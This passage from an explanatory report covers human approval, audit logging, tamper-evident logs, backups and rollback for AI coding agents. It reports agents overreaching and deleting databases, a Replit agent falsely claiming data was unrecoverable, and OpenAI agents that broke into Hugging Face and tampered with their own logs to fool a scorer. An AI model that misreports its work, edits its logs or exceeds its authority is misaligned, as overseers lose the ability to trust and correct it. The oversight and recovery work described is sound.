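Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. The benchmark also used one model, one run per request and the April 2026 version of the classifier, which later changed. Another Claude model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 judgments. The results are weak evidence of auto mode's average performance, but they show that it can be unreliable when a request doesn't specify the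 exact target. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Auto mode for Claude Code* when it launched the preview.

### Which calls need a person

An automated reviewer is a better default than a stream of approval prompts that nobody reads. One reason to have a person approve some calls is that they may know things that no reviewer could find in the session. The shop's employee might know that the accountants still need last year's orders, or that "tidy" has always meant "move to the archive". If there are few such calls, the person can also spend half a minute reading each request. Hossain and colleagues measured 33.2 seconds per detailed request, and at that rate 720 requests would take more than six and a half hours, but three would take under two minutes.

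Claude Code users pay closer attention to plans than to single permission requests. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests. A plan describes the goal and method before work starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean they can spot danger. A plan may also omit the deletion that causes harm.

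People can still make bad decisions when they see few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. These 34 people answered only 18 prompts each, and every prompt described its action in plain words, but 12 of them still approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

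Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided every action. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group. Also, not every approval is an error. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the help.

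A person should therefore check dangerous calls in addition to the automated reviewer, not in place of it. Suppose that the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous calls and the person misses 40% of those that remain. Together they would miss

$$0.17 \times 0.40 = 0.068$$

or 6.8%. But if the person caught only 5% of what the reviewer missed, as in the August study, the two together would still miss about 16%. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the person reads the request and has the information to judge it.

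*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and never allowing some at all. For the shop, that might look like this:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Count old orders | Runs without approval |
| Install a package from an unfamiliar site | Automated reviewer decides |
| Move 48,210 orders to an archive table | Automated reviewer decides |
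| Delete orders from the live database | Automated reviewer and a person must both agree |
| Delete the storage volume | Refused; a person must do it outside the agent |

A person needs to approve calls that could cause a large, permanent loss and are rare enough for someone to read each request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Claude Code supports this even in auto mode. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user's explicit "ask" rules apply before the classifier and still prompt for approval, so a company can choose which calls need it.

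The same study advises agents to confirm the goal and scope before they begin. If the employee replies, "Archive them, don't delete anything", the agent may never issue the mistaken `DELETE`. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a classifier, also receives the user's messages, so it can compare a later `DELETE` with that instruction.

If an agent works overnight, nobody may be there to approve a deletion. The harness can save the request, let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and ask in the morning. Before running an approved call, the harness should check the current state again, since a table that held only old test data at midnight may hold new orders by nine.

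## Audit logs and recovery

Some harmful calls will get past every check, including a person's approval. The shop then needs an audit log to work out what the agent did and backups to restore what it can, both set up before anything went wrong.

### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the employee clicks "Allow" on the `DELETE`, and two weeks later the accountants find that disputed orders are missing. The harness could have written this entry:

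| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 7 October 2026, 10:42:17; session 318, call 6 |
| Request | "Good, tidy those up." |
| Context and memory | Saved copy, including the note "User does not want to confirm deletions" from 14 September |
| Call | `run_sql` with `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-10-01'` |
| Target | The live database |
| Credential | Account `shop_admin` (name only, no password) |
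| Approval | The employee clicked "Allow" at 10:42:09; saved copy of the prompt |
| Result | 48,210 rows deleted and committed |
| Change in state | 61,940 orders before, 13,730 after; list of deleted order numbers |

Nobody could tell from the SQL alone why the deletion went through. The credential field shows that the agent was using an administrator's account instead of the restricted `shop_agent` role, and the saved context shows that the model had read an overly broad note about confirmations. If the approval prompt showed only the SQL, the shop needs a better prompt, but if it mentioned the 312 disputed orders, the shop may need a rule about who can approve deleting them.

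The harness should log everything up to the approval before it runs the call, and add the result afterwards. If the computer crashes before the harness logs the result of a deletion, an investigator can tell from the unfinished entry that the deletion may or may not have happened.

Running the task again can't replace a missing log. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed the assistant OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk before and after each action to see what traces it left. The session transcripts were the richest traces, containing messages, tool calls and the model's written reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert warn that the same input can produce different actions, and therefore different traces, on another run.

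### Why shell history misses actions

A shell's history lists the commands typed into it. An agent's built-in tools can edit a file without using the shell, and `run_sql` sends its query over a database connection, so the shop's `DELETE` would not appear in the shell history.

Qu and colleagues had to record agents' actions for their benchmark of overeager actions, because its traps can detect only recorded actions. They used two recording channels. The first is a shim, a set of substitute programs that the shell finds before the real `rm`, `git`, `curl` and 28 other commands. It records the time, arguments and current folder of each command. The second is the event stream from the agent's own software, which lists its tool calls, including file reads and edits that bypass the shell. They also fingerprinted every file before and after each run to find which had changed.

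By design, each method should capture different actions:

| Action | Shim | Event stream | File comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm notes.txt` in the shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A built-in tool overwrites `notes.txt` | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Python script deletes `notes.txt` | No | Only the call that started the script | Yes |
| A built-in tool reads a password file | No | Yes | No |
| `curl` asks a cloud provider to delete a volume | Yes | Yes | No |

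The file comparison finds changes regardless of how the agent made them, but it does not show which call made each one. It also misses a file that the agent creates and deletes within one run. In the `curl` example, the local records contain the request but not its effect on the provider's machines. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can change a remote service without their recorder detecting it. The shop would also need the logs from the provider and the database.

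### Keeping the log away from the agent

OpenClaw stores its transcripts in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and its runtime logs in `/tmp`. An unrestricted `rm -rf "$HOME"` would delete the transcript of the session that ran it. To preserve the record, the harness can send each entry to another machine through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent must not have access to that account's credential or any credential with greater rights over the log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also places audit logs outside the stores that the agent reads and writes.

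Agents can also alter records deliberately. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research studied transcripts from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the two organizations found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The agents wanted to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately. An agent tidying a database doesn't have that motive, but the case shows why investigators shouldn't rely on a log that the agent could have edited.

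Developers can make tampering easier to detect by linking the entries. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, the harness stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two texts. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An agent that could rewrite the whole log could recompute them all, so the harness also has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent can't reach. The chain can reveal that someone altered an entry, but it can't bring back the original.

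### Why an agent's explanation is not a log

Crane called the PocketOS agent's explanation "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed, and that it had not read Railway's documentation or asked Crane first. But the model generated this explanation afterwards, from a context that probably included the deletion and its consequences.

A log could confirm parts of the agent's statement. The session's earlier calls would show whether the agent had opened the documentation, and its messages would show whether it had asked. No log could confirm that it "guessed", because that is a claim about what happened inside the model. Reasoning that the model wrote before the call is better evidence than the statement because the outcome could not have influenced it, but it may still not reflect what produced the call.

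Lemkin could more easily check the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible. He tried one, and it worked. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent had also said it had destroyed every version of the database. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the restoration and attributed the agent's false claim to hallucination. Press accounts agree that the data was recoverable but differ on whether it was restored through the rollback feature, a backup or manual work.

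After data loss, people should check the agent's claims about recovery against the provider's documentation and, if possible, test them on a copy. They should also save the current state before trying a rollback, because it can overwrite newer data.

Routine reports leave out most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them in Claude Code. If $L$ is the set of logged actions and $M$ is the set of those that the report refers to, the share left out is

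$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{|M|}{|L|}$$

The agents' reports mentioned about one in eleven of their actions. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name the types of action. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the agent's work, so a short report does not by itself suggest that the work needs correcting. Reports tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan than when it had followed it.

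A summary does not need to list every file the agent read, but leaving out an irreversible operation, such as a forced push or recursive deletion, could hide a loss. The sessions included 1,148 commands that matched patterns for such operations, or about one for every five sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to check whether the log supported the claims in reports. The model accepted 66 out of 99 claims, while a person accepted only 36. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts, and the study doesn't show how often reports contain false claims.

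### Noticing a loss in time

A log can help prevent harm only if a person or program reads it and can act on it. The agents' intrusion at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, about a week after the intrusion.

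Earlier alerts had not led OpenAI to stop the agents permanently. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to the same cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken over an internal software service, so they shut down the affected copy and replaced credentials. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed two days later. The monitoring worked both times, but the response was too weak. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem.

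Even a 30-minute alert would come too late to stop a nine-second deletion. It could still help with recovery if the provider keeps deleted data for a while. If $w$ is how long a recoverable copy survives, the shop can recover when

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} < w$$

If nobody noticed a deletion for a week, as happened with the intrusion, Railway's 48-hour window would have closed long before.

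Automatic rules can shorten the delay. The shop could alert Anna whenever a session deletes more than 1,000 rows. It could also compare the database's log with the harness's log every few minutes. A deletion that appears only in the database's log came from a program that bypassed the harness, such as a script the agent had written.

### Privacy, storage and legal duties

A complete log contains whatever the agent read, which for the shop includes names, addresses and complaints. OpenClaw's folder holds login tokens and users' voice notes as well as its transcripts. The shop should remove passwords before saving an entry, restrict who can read the log, and delete full contexts sooner than the short entries. It might keep contexts for 30 days and the short entries for a year. After 30 days, an investigator could still identify the call and the account but might not know why the model wrote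 the call.

Log size depends mostly on how the harness saves contexts. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged about 61 tool calls. If each context were half a megabyte and the harness saved a full copy for every call, one session would take about 30 MB, and 1,000 sessions a day would take 30 GB. Because each context repeats most of the previous one, saving only the new text would reduce this to perhaps 1 MB per session.

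The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that manages a shop's orders would not normally count as high-risk.

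### Backups that survive the agent

A backup protects data only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. The call that deleted PocketOS's volume also made its ordinary backups inaccessible, and Abdelwahab says Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane has since confirmed he got the data back.

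The lack of a delay on API deletions had already affected another Railway customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent.

Customers may also overestimate what a provider's backups cover. After the `DROP SCHEMA` loss, docrocket-mad cited Railway's statement about disaster backups and asked for the same recovery, but did not get it. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the data from PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, a record of recent changes.

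How long a provider keeps backups also affects whether deleted data can be recovered. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If the shop uses all three schedules and the accountants notice the missing orders 14 days after the deletion, every remaining daily backup will be too recent to contain them, but a weekly backup from before the deletion will still exist.

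Restoring that backup over the live database would erase two to three weeks of new orders. Instead, Anna can load it into a separate database and copy back only the 48,210 orders listed in the log. Any changes made to those orders between the backup and the deletion would still be missing.

Anna should practise recovery before she needs it. Once a month, she could restore the latest backup to an empty server, compare the row counts, open a few orders and record how long the restore took. This would reveal a backup job that had been failing for weeks or had skipped a table.

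### Soft deletion and snapshots

Soft deletion marks data as deleted without removing it. The shop could add a column called `deleted_at` and have its software hide any order with a date there. The agent's tidy-up would then be:

```
UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = now()
WHERE created_at < '2024-10-01';
```

Anna can undo this by clearing the date. A separate program with its own account could permanently delete the rows after 30 days, so the agent's account would not need permission to delete anything. When a customer asks the shop to erase personal data, the shop needs a faster procedure that only a person can start.

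If the agent has to delete rows, the harness can take a snapshot just before the call. The latest backup in the example is from 2 a.m., so restoring it would lose more than eight hours of changes, while restoring the snapshot would lose almost none. Replit's agent saves checkpoints as it works, and according to Replit's documentation, each one includes the project's files, the conversation and the contents of the database. Rolling back to a checkpoint discards later work, so an agent shouldn't be able to do it without approval either.

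### Research on undoing agents' actions

GoEx (2024), a system from the University of California, Berkeley, was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs an agent's tool calls. Its designers argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result. GoEx therefore let users reverse actions and, for those that can't be reversed, limited the damage the agent could do. Few researchers have worked on the problem since. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

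Undoing a session means restoring both the agent's context and its environment. Deleting messages from the conversation does not bring back a file. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which saved copies of the system restored local files and processes that rewinding the conversation had not. Conversely, if Anna restores the orders but leaves a note in the agent's memory that old orders are gone, the agent may later act on it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and environment together and keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can use what it learned.

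Remote services need a different method, because a saved copy of the agent's computer does not include them. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems based on the saga, a database technique from 1987. Each step $o_i$ has a compensating action $c_i$ that counteracts it. If the agent has completed $k$ steps when something goes wrong, the software runs

$$c_k, c_{k-1}, \dots, c_1$$

If an agent wrongly cancels an order by changing its status, refunding the customer and sending an email, recovery can restore the status exactly. It can only compensate for the refund and the email, by asking the customer to pay again and emailing a correction.

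SagaLLM (2025) has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, so a mistake in the plan can also spoil the recovery. STRATUS (2026) keeps a list of completed actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a severity measure worsens. POLAR argues that people can't inspect the recovery path in either system until the actions have run, so it estimates how reversible each action is before running it.

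Restoring an agent to a saved state can cause new damage. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The harness later returns the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again. Banks use a reference number to recognize repeated requests, but the model writes a new number for the second request. The bank therefore treats it as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. None of the 12 agent frameworks that *ACRFence* surveyed guaranteed that a call would take effect only once.

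*ACRFence* prevents such repeats by recording irreversible effects and checking that record after a restore. This works only if someone has correctly identified the irreversible effects, and the evidence so far comes from a prototype. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) advises retrying a call only if there is evidence that it never ran, if repeating it changes nothing, or if the receiving service discards duplicates. A log entry without a result doesn't show that any of these conditions holds, so the harness should ask the bank whether the payment went through before paying again.

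PocketOS had a similar mismatch after it restored its three-month-old backup. Newer customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe still had their accounts and was billing them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

For some actions, a later step can only reduce the harm:

| Action | What the shop can do | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the wrong customer | Send an apology and ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient may have read or copied it |
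| Payment to the wrong account | Ask the bank or recipient to return it | The loss, if they refuse or the money has gone |
| Password sent to an outside service | Replace the password | Anything someone did with it in the meantime |
| Deletion of the only copy of a record | Rebuild it from receipts and emails | Details that nobody recorded elsewhere |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by whether a later step can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. The shop can also have the agent do irreversible actions last. When the agent cancels an order, it could change the status first and hold the refund and email in a queue for an hour. If someone notices a mistake within that hour, the shop can restore the status and empty the queue before the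 customer receives anything.
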